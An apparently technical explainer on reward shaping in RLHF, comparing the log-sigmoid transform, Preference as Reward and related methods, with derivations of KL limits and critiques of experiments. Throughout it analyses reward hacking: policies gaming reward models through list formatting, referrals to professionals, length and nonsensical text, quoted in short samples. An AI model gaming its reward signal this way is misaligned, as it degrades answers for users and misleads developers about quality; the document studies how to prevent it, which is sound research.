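| 2 | 88% | −0.127 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 99.75% | −0.002 | 0.0025 |

A response that scores the same as the reference can gain at most another 0.693 in transformed reward, while one that scores far below it can still gain several points.

Wang and colleagues give the example of two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Their raw scores exceed the reference's by 4.60 and 6.91. With β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by e^2.31, or about 10. If the reference is already good, people would hardly notice the difference, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell the two responses apart. Training on the transformed score multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

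The transform has little effect on the differences between low scores. For two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, exponentiating the difference in raw scores gives a factor of 11, while exponentiating the difference in transformed rewards gives a factor of 10.

A smaller β magnifies the contrast for high-scoring responses. With the raw helpfulness score, Wang and colleagues used a β as low as about 0.09, at which the ideal policy would favor the 0.999 response by a factor of more than 10¹¹. PPO would not get near such a ratio, but the objective keeps rewarding movement toward it. With the transform, their lowest β was about 0.02 (1/β = 49), so the ideal policy weights a response by its probability of winning 49 independent comparisons with the reference. That probability is 61% for the 0.99 response and 95% for the 0.999 response, so the factor is still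 only 1.56.

The aim of sampling good responses describes the optimum exactly only at β = 1. At β = 0.02, the target is much stricter, and a response with an even chance of beating the reference has almost no probability under it.

### Choosing the reference

The reference score determines where the curve bends. Take two responses to one prompt, with scores of 0 and 1, and try three references:

| Reference score | Gap after the transform | Factor on the odds at β = 1 |
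|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.0016 | 1.002 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 1.46 |
| 6 | 0.996 | 2.71 |

With the reference at −6, both responses already count as good, so training barely favors the better one. If both are mediocre, training stalls while there is still much to improve. With the reference at 6, the transformed reward is nearly r − 6, which differs from the raw score only by a constant, so the transform has almost no effect.

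Wang and colleagues recommend a level that represents a good response, that the policy can reach, and at which the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. Their default for helpfulness is the 85th percentile of scores for the starting policy's responses to the prompt.

To estimate it, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and scored them with the reward model. They trained one model to predict the mean of a prompt's scores and another to predict the standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, any percentile is the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations (about 1.04 for the 85th), so the same two models can estimate any percentile. The estimate will be inaccurate for prompts with skewed scores, such as those the starting policy usually answers well but sometimes fails badly.

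For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used canned refusals as the reference, sampling variations of "I can't answer that". These are harmless enough for almost any prompt, so a policy trained only on harmlessness needs little extra reward for exceeding them. Refusals would be a poor reference for helpfulness, because nearly any attempt at an answer would beat them and the reward would flatten immediately.

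The transform's slope also varies more across responses when their scores are more widely spread. Suppose a prompt's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the reference is the 85th percentile. The slope is 0.74 for an average response and 0.22 for one at the 99th percentile, so the same small gain in score adds less than a third as much reward at the top. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the slopes are 0.58 and 0.40, so at the start of training the transform acts mostly like a larger β. The slope falls further once training has pushed scores well past the reference. With the median as the reference and a standard deviation of 1, the slopes would be 0.50 and 0.09. A lower reference percentile therefore flattens the reward more at the top, but it also weakens the incentive to improve average responses.

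### Tests with one reward model

Wang and colleagues tested helpfulness and harmlessness separately, using the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had published with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*. They used half of each set to train the reward model and half to train the policy. The reward model was T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred responses from the helpfulness data.

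They trained with PPO for 20,000 steps, which was enough for every run to settle, and repeated the training with different values of β. For helpfulness, they used eight values between 0.09 and 0.29 with the raw score and eight between 0.02 and 0.14 with the transformed score. The transform shrinks score gaps, so it needs a smaller β to reach the same KL divergence.

Wang and colleagues evaluated responses in two ways. First, they trained T5-XXL, a much larger model, on the same comparisons as the reward model. A response won on helpfulness if its T5-XXL score exceeded the 85th percentile of scores for the starting policy's responses, and on harmlessness if it exceeded the 95th. Second, they prompted a medium-sized PaLM 2 model to choose between a response from the trained policy and one from the starting policy. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight choices per order, and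 took the majority.

The transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw score at every level of KL divergence, on both tasks and with both judges. Changing the reward's shape therefore improved the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, which changing β had not done in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The T5-XXL measure of helpfulness is close to the transform's training objective, because the transform's reference level and the measure's threshold for winning are both the 85th percentile. A policy trained on the raw score is also rewarded for far exceeding that threshold, which this measure does not count. Wang and colleagues report that the results were similar with other percentiles. The PaLM 2 judge avoids this overlap by comparing responses with random samples from the starting policy.

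T5-XXL was also trained on the same comparisons as the reward model, so it may share that model's errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in *Helping or Herding?*, which used a very similar setup, with the same helpfulness data, a PaLM-2-XXS policy, and T5 models as reward model and judge. A prompted PaLM 2 judge, which was not trained on those comparisons, revealed more reward hacking than T5-XXL did. Shared errors should favor whichever policy exploits the reward model more. If that is the policy trained on the raw score, T5-XXL understates the transform's advantage.

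No humans judged the responses, and the models were small. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, T5-base reward models picked the preferred response in about 67% of held-out helpfulness comparisons, and T5-XXL in 71.5%. Reward models this inaccurate make many errors that a policy can exploit, so the transform may help less with better ones. The transform also doesn't always prevent reward hacking with small models, as Fu and colleagues found with Gemma2-2B.

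### Fewer extremes and fewer shortcuts

Wang and colleagues expected the transform to limit reward hacking and leave fewer prompts with poor responses. To test this, they compared the reward model's scores for responses from pairs of policies with about the same KL divergence, one trained on the raw score and the other on the transformed score. The policies trained on the transformed score had fewer very high and very low scores.

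The transform should lead to fewer low scores because it rewards improvement most on prompts where responses are still poor. This matters because a real policy uses one network for all prompts and trains for a limited time, so it may neglect some prompts in favor of others. An ideal optimizer wouldn't face this trade-off, since in the formula for the optimum, the policy for one prompt doesn't depend on any other prompt.

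Fewer high scores could mean less reward hacking, or they could mean that the policy lost some real improvements. Wang and colleagues therefore grouped the responses by their score from the T5-base reward model and looked at the T5-XXL scores in each group. Training on the raw score produced responses whose high T5-base scores were only partly supported by their T5-XXL scores. The transform reduced this mismatch, most clearly among the highest-scoring responses.

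Eisenstein and colleagues also counted two shortcuts, features that raise the reward without improving the response. One is writing answers as lists, which policies often learn to do when trained for helpfulness. Lists appeared in roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the comparisons, so annotators did not clearly favor them. After RLHF, the share rose to roughly 50%. Averaging the scores of five reward models did not prevent this, because the models made the same mistake.

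On harmlessness, the shortcut was to advise the user to consult a professional. Wang and colleagues found it by analyzing the topics in responses from a policy trained on the raw score until its KL divergence was about 14 nats. They picked seven words for helpers, including "therapist", "lawyer" and "police", from the most frequent words in the dominant topic, and counted the responses that contained any of them.

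Both shortcuts became much more common with the raw score, and the transform substantially reduced them. A plausible reason is that a list or a referral adds about the same amount to the raw score of almost any response. After the transform, it adds little to the reward of a response already well above the reference, but still adds nearly the full amount for a response far below it, so the transform does not remove the incentive entirely.

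The harmlessness count is weaker evidence than the helpfulness count. Wang and colleagues chose the seven words from the output of a policy trained on the raw score, so a policy trained on the transformed score could have learned another shortcut that the word list does not cover. For the helpfulness count, they took the list pattern from earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues, not from the policies they were comparing.

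### Centering and log-sigmoid separately

The transform subtracts the reference score and then applies log σ. Wang and colleagues tested each operation alone on the helpfulness task, and neither improved on the raw score.

Centering alone made no difference, as expected, because it doesn't change the optimum. It can make policy updates less noisy, but PPO's critic probably already removes most of that noise.

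Applying log σ to the uncentered score gave worse results than using the raw score. Without centering, the transform uses a reference score of zero for every prompt, but zero has no fixed meaning on the reward model's scale. Suppose two prompts have equally good responses, but the arbitrary offsets put the scores around 4 for the first prompt and around −4 for the second. The slope of log σ is 0.018 for the first prompt and 0.98 for the second. For small score gaps, this is like multiplying β by 56 on the first prompt and leaving it almost unchanged on the second. The policy learns almost nothing from the first prompt, and no single β can correct both.

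A developer could also deal with the offset when training the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues did so for another reason, to make the scores of several reward models comparable. They added a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the scores for each prompt toward an average of zero. With such a reward model, the reference level for log σ(r) would be roughly the average response in the comparisons. Many policies would exceed that level more easily than the 85th percentile of their own responses, so the reward could still flatten too early.

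Saturation can stall training even when a score of zero has a meaning. *SHIFT* (2026) describes a training method for video generators in which the reward model is a binary classifier that returns log-odds. With σ(r) as the reward, large positive or negative scores left almost no difference between the samples in a group, and training effectively stopped. The method therefore uses the raw score and clips the advantages. The log-sigmoid would have avoided part of the problem, since it flattens only for large positive scores, while σ also flattens for large negative ones. Fu and colleagues also found that centered sigmoid-type curves gave higher win rates than uncentered ones.

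### Other definitions of good

The formula depends on the chosen aim. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) starts from the calibrated reward C(x, y), the share of the starting policy's responses to prompt x that score lower than y. This amounts to replacing the fixed reference with a random response from the starting policy and counting y as good exactly when it scores higher. The probability that y is good is then C, and the same derivation gives log C as the reward. Balashankar and colleagues note that training on log C makes the policy imitate best-of-n sampling. The match is exact at β = 1/(n − 1) if no two responses have the same score, because the probability that a response is the best of n is proportional to π0 · C^(n−1).

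The logarithm is also a choice, which comes from the aim of sampling responses conditional on their being good. If a developer instead wants to maximize the probability that a response is good, minus the usual KL penalty, the reward is that probability itself, without the logarithm. Balashankar and colleagues show that using C in this way gives the best trade-off between KL divergence and win rate against the starting policy, as judged by the reward model.

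The two aims differ most for poor responses. If the reward is the probability of beating the reference, raising that probability from 1% to 50% adds 0.49 to the reward, and so does raising it from 50% to 99%. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability, the first increase adds 3.91 and the second adds 0.68. The log-sigmoid transform therefore suits a developer who mainly wants to avoid responses that almost everyone would reject. It also allows the transformed scores of several reward models to be added, since the sum is the log-probability that a response is good in every respect if the judgements are independent. By this argument, the plain sigmoid is better for a developer who uses a single reward model and cares about the win rate.

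## The sigmoid transform and its rivals in one test

In a paper first released in February 2025, Fu and colleagues use the sigmoid transform as the reward and call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). They compare PAR with the log-sigmoid transform and six other remedies for reward hacking in one training set-up. PAR did best at the end of training, while the log-sigmoid finished slightly below the starting policy on a win rate corrected for response length. But neither PAR nor the log-sigmoid clearly beat the raw score when each method was measured at its best point in training.

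### How PAR scores a response

For each prompt, PAR samples M reference responses from the starting policy. It then gives the trained policy's response the reward

u(x, y) = (1/M) · Σₘ σ(r(x, y) − r_ref,m)

Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer the response over one of the references. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5 at the start, when the policy is still a copy of the model that generated the references.

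Fu and colleagues used ten references by default but found that one was enough. This makes sense because the number of references doesn't change a response's expected reward, which is the probability, according to the reward model, that the response beats a random one from the starting policy. Extra references only reduce the noise. With one reference, half of the initial variance in r − r_ref for a given prompt comes from the reference, but training averages this noise over many prompts. References also add little computation to training, since the starting policy never changes and developers can sample and score them beforehand.

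The slope of σ(z) is σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), where z is the response's lead over the reference. The factor 1 − σ(z) is the slope of the log-sigmoid, and σ(z) is the probability that the response beats the reference.

| Lead over the reference, z | PAR reward (one reference) | PAR slope | Log-sigmoid slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

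The two transforms are almost equally flat for very good responses, but PAR is also flat for very bad ones. Raising a response from 6 points below the reference to 5 points below adds 0.996 to the log-sigmoid reward and only 0.004 to PAR's. If all of a policy's responses to some prompt are that bad, PAR provides almost no signal for improving them. This should be rare at first because the policy and the references come from the same model. If the policy gets much worse on a prompt later in training, though, the KL penalty may do more than the reward to pull it back.

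Using several references makes both flat regions of the sigmoid less flat. Suppose a prompt has two references that score −2 and 2, instead of one that scores 0. For a response that scores −6, the average slope is 0.009, nearly four times as steep as with the single reference. For a response that scores 0, the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.10.

### Two theorems about variance

Fu and colleagues support PAR with two theorems. One concerns the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given token to the end of the response and the quantity that PPO's critic learns to predict. Some training set-ups multiply later rewards by powers of a discount between 0 and 1, so that they count for less. If the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1 and the discount is below 1, the theorem says that

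variance of the return ≤ 1/(1 − discount)²

In the proof, the largest possible rewards add up to at most 1/(1 − discount) in either direction. A quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, so the variance of the total is at most 1/(1 − discount)². At a discount of 0.99, this bound is 10,000. At 1.0, the value Fu and colleagues used for training, it is infinite, so the theorem doesn't limit the variance in their own runs.

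PAR gives its reward once, at the last token, so this part of the return lies between 0 and 1 and its variance is at most 1/4 for any discount factor up to 1. The KL penalty also contributes to the return, but its effect is small with a coefficient of 0.005. The penalty is only 0.25 even for a response that the policy has made e⁵⁰ times as likely. Raw scores have no fixed limit, and their variance can grow throughout training.

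This supports bounding the reward, but not the sigmoid in particular, because a straight line from 0 to 1 has the same variance bound. Small variance alone doesn't help the critic. Dividing every raw score by 100 would shrink the variance 10,000-fold, but it would also shrink the differences that the critic has to predict.

Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was more stable with PAR than with the raw score. Part of that difference may come from the scale of the rewards. The loss is a squared error, so halving all rewards and predictions would divide it by four without making the predictions any more informative.

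The other theorem is that, among all rewards that average σ(r − r_ref) for a given response and reference, the average itself gives the least noisy policy update. Suppose σ(r − r_ref) is 0.73, meaning the response has a 73% chance of beating its reference. A developer could give it a reward of 0.73, or give it 1 with a probability of 73% and 0 otherwise. Both rewards average 0.73, but the random one adds a variance of 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20.

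Fu and colleagues present this theorem as a reason to choose the sigmoid, but it can't help a developer choose between the sigmoid and another curve because it assumes that the reward should average σ(r − r_ref). The same proof would show that a reward of log σ(r − r_ref) is less noisy than any random reward with that average, and it would work for the raw score too. The theorem is relevant to a developer who is choosing between the preference probability and a single simulated vote.

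### The comparison

The main test used Gemma2-2B and UltraFeedback Binarized, a public dataset of response comparisons. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses for two epochs to produce the starting policy. They trained a reward model of the same size for one epoch and used a copy of it to initialize the critic. They ran PPO for one epoch with a KL coefficient of 0.005 and evaluated the policy ten times during training. DeepSeek-V3 compared each response with one from the starting policy, seeing the pair in both orders. They also tested the methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where PAR again kept a high win rate for the whole epoch.

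Besides PAR and the raw score, the test included four ways of changing the score and three of changing the reward model. Min-max scaling mapped the lowest score seen so far to 0 and the highest to 1. Whitening used a running mean and standard deviation, and clipping cut off scores more than one standard deviation from the running mean. The log-sigmoid used the 85th percentile of the reference scores, as Wang and colleagues recommend. WARM averaged the weights of several reward models, ODIN separated quality from length and trained only on the quality score, and an L2 penalty discouraged large scores during reward model training.

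The table shows results on two benchmarks after one epoch of PPO. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the win rate against the starting policy, corrected here for response length. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 4.73 |
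| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Whitening | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 1.36 |
| L2 penalty | 0.0% | 1.45 |

A win rate near zero means the policy had become useless. When a user asked for help with slides about chip design in aerospace and defence, the policy trained on the raw score answered with phrases such as "celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". Its responses on AlpacaEval were also more than twice as long as the starting policy's, even though training lowered the scores of long responses. On Anthropic's data, some failures were less obvious. Asked to compare the price of a trip to the Caribbean with one to Las Vegas, the policy praised the Caribbean's beaches and resorts instead.

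The log-sigmoid policy avoided this failure and won 53.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the starting policy. Its win rate fell below half only after correction for its longer responses. It also scored higher on MT-Bench than both the starting policy and WARM. It was probably past its peak and still declining when training ended.

PAR's lead over min-max scaling is less certain than its lead over the raw score. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 1.6 points on a win rate near 70%, and PAR leads by 3.8 points. In an earlier abstract, listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Fu and colleagues claimed a lead of at least 5 points over every competing approach. The lead over min-max scaling is smaller than that in the table above, and also without the length correction, where it is 4.4 points.

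### Peak performance and endurance

Fu and colleagues also compared the methods at their best checkpoints, where the differences nearly disappeared. The raw score reached a length-controlled win rate of 70.5%, the log-sigmoid 72.2% and PAR 69.4%. PAR's figure is lower than the 70.8% it reached at the end of the epoch, presumably because the researchers picked the best checkpoint by its win rate on a separate test set. This 1.4-point gap between two good PAR checkpoints suggests that differences of that size mean little.

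Training on the raw score produced about as good a policy as PAR, but that policy then got worse, while PAR's stayed good until the end of the epoch. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that PAR "does not substantially improve peak performance". PAR still had a high win rate when they extended training to two epochs, but they expect long enough training to lead to reward hacking with any reward shaping.

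A developer who can recognize the peak could train on the raw score, stop at the peak and lose nothing by this measure. But the reward keeps rising while quality falls, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. That takes a separate judge that doesn't share the reward model's mistakes, and the developer has to run it on checkpoints often enough to catch the peak.

The stopping point from one run may not suit another. In Fu and colleagues' experiments on Anthropic's comparisons, Gemma2-2B began to show reward hacking after about 10,000 steps and Gemma2-9B after about 1,500. They had adjusted the learning rate for each model, so size may not be the cause, but a developer who trained the 9B model for 10,000 steps because that suited the 2B model would have ended up with a broken policy. The choice of stopping point matters less with a reward that keeps performance high for longer.

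### How much could a stronger KL penalty explain?

Every method in the main test used the same KL coefficient (β), 0.005. This makes the methods harder to compare because the transforms change the size of the score gaps, and shrinking the gaps has the same effect as raising β. When a response scores the same as its reference, PAR's slope is 0.25, so for small changes in score, a β of 0.005 acts like 0.02 on the raw score. When the response scores 4 points higher than its reference, the slope is 0.018 and the same β acts like 0.28. The PPO code also rescaled the advantages in each batch to a common size, which can offset a small reward but leaves the KL penalty larger relative to the reward.

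When Fu and colleagues trained on the raw score, raising the KL coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Capping the score at a fixed value had a similar effect. The raw-score run in the main table used a β of 0.005, so it is a weak baseline, and some of PAR's advantage over it might disappear with a better β.

Min-max scaling supports this explanation because it came within 3.8 points of PAR without the saturating curve that PAR is supposed to need. It is linear within the range of scores seen so far, so at any moment it only shifts the score and changes the effective KL coefficient. If scores have ranged from −10 to 10, for example, it divides them by 20, and a coefficient of 0.005 acts like 0.1. The range can only grow, so when a policy exploits the reward model and reaches a new highest score, the scaling shrinks all later score gaps and strengthens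 the KL penalty.

Whitening also rescales the score linearly, but it divides by the standard deviation, which is much smaller than the full range. With a standard deviation of 2, the effective coefficient would be only 0.01, which may explain why whitening failed and min-max scaling succeeded.

Fu and colleagues plot their results against the number of training examples, not KL divergence, so the plots don't show whether PAR does more than strengthen the KL penalty. They found that PAR holds up longer in training but peaks no higher. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that a larger β would have the same effect, because raising β slowed the policy's movement without improving the gold score at a given KL divergence. But a constant β can't reproduce PAR's changing slope, which allows fast learning at the start and slows learning only when scores are high.

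### Which parts of the curve matter

Fu and colleagues draw two design principles from their experiments: the reward should have a limit, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. To test the second principle, they compared several curves of roughly the same shape, including steeper sigmoids, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and a polynomial approximation. They applied the curves to both centered and raw reward model scores.

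Every centered version had a higher win rate than its uncentered counterpart. Centering puts the rewards for the policy's first responses near zero, where these curves are steepest. Without centering, a prompt's arbitrary offset can put those rewards on a flat part of the curve, which for a sigmoid could be either end.

The choice among centered curves matters less than you might expect from their names. Tanh(z) equals 2σ(2z) − 1, so it is a sigmoid that doubles the score before transforming it and covers twice the range of rewards. Subtracting 1 does not change the optimum, and doubling the range is the same as halving β.

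One deliberately different curve was a steep sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right, σ(3(z − 3)), which rises slowly at first and then abruptly. At z = 0, its slope is 0.0004, nearly 700 times smaller than PAR's. At z = 3, where the response already has a 95% chance of beating the reference, its slope is 0.75, about 17 times larger than PAR's. The policy learned slowly at first, as expected, and showed reward hacking later.

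This curve also lies between 0 and 1, so limiting the reward is not enough to prevent reward hacking. Where the reward is steep also matters. The slow-start curve gives most of its credit for raising the lead from 2 to 4 points, a range where the calibration curve had shown the reward model to be unreliable. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the slow start from that of the steep section at 3. Testing a curve that starts like PAR and has a second steep section higher up would separate them.

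### Other models and training algorithms

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared PAR only with the raw score, using Anthropic's comparisons, four base models and GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, the results depended on the base model:

| Base model | Raw score | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | win rate declines after about 10,000 steps | win rate improves steadily |
| Gemma2-9B | reward hacking from about 1,500 steps, then collapse to a win rate of zero | stable throughout |
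| Llama3.1-8B | reward hacking, then a sharp collapse | win rate stays above 60% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | improves gradually | improves gradually |

When Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed, the proxy reward eventually fell along with the win rate. Reward hacking alone doesn't explain this, because a policy that exploits a reward model's errors should still earn high scores. The optimization itself had broken down. A plausible cause is that the critic predicted large and variable rewards badly, which makes the advantages erratic and can push the policy to take large steps in the wrong direction. Bounded rewards limit the size of the critic's errors.

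The results with the other algorithms fit this explanation. PAR also beat the raw score with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which has a critic but lacks PPO's clipped ratio. PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic, but GRPO also normalizes rewards within each group, so the missing critic may not be the only reason.

On Gemma2-2B, PAR with PPO outperformed direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model and therefore no reward transform. Fu and colleagues nevertheless describe DPO as simple and already very effective on this kind of data, which limits the practical case for PAR in ordinary dialogue. They leave reasoning tasks to future work. With Qwen3-4B-Base, training did not fail without PAR, and PAR brought no clear gain.

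Two of the paper's authors also compared 200 of the Gemma2-2B policy's responses with reference responses. Counting ties as half, one preferred the PAR policy in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. On individual examples, each agreed with GPT-5-nano about 75% of the time, and they agreed with each other 78% of the time. This supports GPT-5-nano's verdicts on PAR, though the annotators had a stake in the result. The sample contained no responses from policies trained on the raw score, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5-nano recognizes reward hacking.

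### Why the log-sigmoid did well in one paper and badly in the other

Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid gave a higher win rate than the raw score at every KL divergence. In Fu and colleagues' test, it ended far behind PAR and, after the correction for length, slightly below the starting policy. The results conflict mainly late in training, since the log-sigmoid's best checkpoint in Fu and colleagues' test had a win rate of 72.2%, slightly above the raw score's best. Neither group tested why the log-sigmoid declined after that checkpoint, so the explanations below are inferred from differences between the two set-ups.

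The most obvious difference between the two studies is the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues tried eight values of β with the transform, the lowest about 0.02, while Fu and colleagues used 0.005. Raising the lead over the reference from 4 to 6 points adds only 0.016 to the log-sigmoid reward. At β = 0.02, this gain offsets the penalty on at most 0.8 nats of extra KL divergence. At β = 0.005, it offsets the penalty on 3.1 nats, so a policy can still benefit from diverging much further to reach scores that the transform was meant to discount.

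The penalty also affects how much the length of training matters. Wang and colleagues compared policies only after every run had settled. A strong enough penalty can make a policy settle before it reaches the scores where the reward model fails, but with a weak one the policy may train past its best state, so the result depends on when it is measured. Fu and colleagues measured their 47.6% at the end of one epoch, well after the best checkpoint.

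A weak penalty can't be the whole explanation, because PAR had the same coefficient and held up. PAR's reward also rises by only 0.016 when a response's lead over the reference grows from 4 to 6. But PAR compares a response with ordinary samples from the starting policy, while the log-sigmoid compares it with the 85th percentile of those samples' scores, so the log-sigmoid's reward flattens later. Suppose the starting policy's scores for a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For a response 4 points above their average, the log-sigmoid's slope is 0.049 and PAR's, averaged over many references, is 0.026, so the log-sigmoid's reward rises nearly twice as fast with further gains.

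The transforms also treat very bad responses differently, which could affect the critic's training. If a policy's responses usually score 1 to 3 points above their references, their rewards span roughly a quarter of a point under either transform. A response that scores 10 points below its reference gets almost 0 under PAR, about 0.9 below the usual reward, but −10 under the log-sigmoid. The drop is about 4 times the usual spread under PAR and 37 times under the log-sigmoid. Because the critic minimizes squared errors, a few such responses could dominate its training under the log-sigmoid. Wang and colleagues also trained a critic with the log-sigmoid and did not report this problem, perhaps because their stronger penalty kept the policy close to text that rarely scored so low.

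Wang and colleagues also used a much smaller reward model, different comparisons and different judges, so something other than the transforms may be the cause. A more direct test would run both transforms with the same reference level over a range of β, once with PPO and once without a critic. If the log-sigmoid still declined earlier without a critic at equal KL divergence, the shape of its curve would be the most likely cause.

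## How a bounded reward limits the movement of the policy

PAR kept its win rate for a whole epoch with a KL coefficient β of only 0.005, possibly because its reward always lies between 0 and 1. With a bounded reward, the KL penalty must eventually outweigh anything the policy could still gain by moving further. How soon this happens depends on the range of the reward divided by β. At the β in Fu and colleagues' test, the range alone restrains the policy very little.

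### When one response always wins

Without a bound on the reward, the KL penalty can fail to limit how far the policy moves. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) gives the example of a prompt with two responses, A and B, where everyone prefers A. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a 100% chance of winning only if its score is infinitely higher than B's. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), which is then infinite for every β. The policy therefore never produces B, even if B is a good answer and β is very large. More generally, the KL penalty restrains the policy less as the annotators become more unanimous.

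Votes can also be unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about 51% of the time. With a single vote per pair, one side always gets 100% of the votes.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write the training objective in terms of preference probabilities:

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

The response y comes from the policy, y′ is a competing response from a fixed distribution, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function of q, the probability that y is preferred to y′. The log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), give standard RLHF, because under the Bradley-Terry model their average over y′ equals r(y) minus a constant. The log-odds go to infinity as q approaches 1, but a bounded Ψ does not. The simplest bounded choice is Ψ(q) = q, which makes the reward the preference probability.

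Suppose the starting policy produces A and B equally often, and the rivals are also half A and half B. A wins half its comparisons with another A and all its comparisons with B, so its reward is 0.75, and B's is 0.25. Training now multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.5/β). A ends with 62% of the probability at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, so the developer can again control how far the policy moves by choosing β.

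An ordinary reward model never returns an infinite score, so it fits unanimous votes imperfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this is one reason RLHF works better in practice than the argument suggests, and that direct preference optimization loses this protection because it fits no separate reward model. A finite gap in reward can still leave the policy almost unrestrained. At β = 0.1, a gap of 10 points multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰.

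The log-sigmoid transform bounds the reward only from above. A response that always beats the reference gets a reward of 0, while one that ties with it gets −0.693. The optimal policy therefore multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by 2^(1/β), or 1,024 at β = 0.1. But a response that always loses to the reference gets a reward of minus infinity, so the optimal policy gives it zero probability at any β.

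### How far the optimum can move

Let the transformed reward u lie between 0 and B. For clipping at −c and c, B is 2c, since adding a constant changes nothing. The optimal policy satisfies

π\*(y|x)/π0(y|x) = exp(u(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The numerator lies between 1 and e^(B/β). So does Z(x), because it is the starting policy's average of the numerator. The ratio π\*/π0 therefore lies between e^(−B/β) and e^(B/β).

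The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio under π\*, so it is at most B/β. The starting reward often gives a tighter limit. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the objective as the starting policy, whose KL divergence is zero, so β · KL cannot exceed the gain in average reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the exact relation:

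gain = β · [KL(π\* ‖ π0) + KL(π0 ‖ π\*)]

PAR's average reward starts at 0.5 and can rise by at most 0.5, so its KL limit is 0.5/β, half the general one.

A different limit is better when β is large. Imagine raising 1/β gradually from zero, and write s for its current value. The KL divergence of the optimal policy then grows at a rate of s times the variance of u under that policy. The variance of a quantity confined to an interval of width B is at most B²/4. Adding up the growth from s = 0 to s = 1/β gives

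KL(π\* ‖ π0) ≤ B²/(8β²)

This is tighter than B/β whenever β is greater than B/8.

The gain in average reward also has a limit, which applies to any policy and not only the optimal one. Moving a share δ of the probability from some responses to others can raise the average reward by at most B · δ. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that δ is at most √(KL/2). Hence

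gain ≤ B · √(KL/2)

The table gives the limits for B = 1. The last column gives the actual KL divergence of the optimal policy when the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| β | Largest π\*/π0 | B/β | B²/(8β²) | Actual KL, evenly spread rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 2 nats | 0.5 nats | 0.15 nats |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 20 nats | 50 nats | 2.0 nats |
| 0.005 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 200 nats | 5,000 nats | 4.3 nats |

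At β = 0.5, the KL divergence is at most 0.5 nats, so the average reward can rise by at most 0.5. At the two smaller values of β, the formula gives upper limits of 3.2 and 10 on the gain, which aren't useful because the reward can't exceed 1.

A limit of 200 nats, or PAR's 100, is too loose to explain Fu and colleagues' results. Best-of-n sampling with 60,000 candidates moves only about 10 nats from the starting policy. Over a 400-token response, 200 nats is half a nat per token, which is more than enough for a policy to learn nonsense. Fu and colleagues' slow-start sigmoid is direct evidence that the limit is too loose, since it has the same range as PAR and still led to reward hacking.

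The last column shows that the optimal policy may stay far below the limit. With evenly spread rewards and β = 0.005, its KL divergence from the starting policy is 4.3 nats, while the limit is 200. It draws mostly from the top 1% of responses, whose rewards differ too little to outweigh the KL penalty for moving further. If the raw scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy's KL divergence at the same β would be 1/(2β²), or 20,000 nats. The policy can approach the 200-nat limit only if the highest rewards belong to responses that the starting policy would almost never give.

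The flat top of PAR's curve restrains the policy more strongly late in training. Once all responses score 4 points above their references, their reward can rise by at most another 0.018, which justifies at most 3.6 nats of further movement at β = 0.005. With the raw score, each additional point would justify up to 200 nats.

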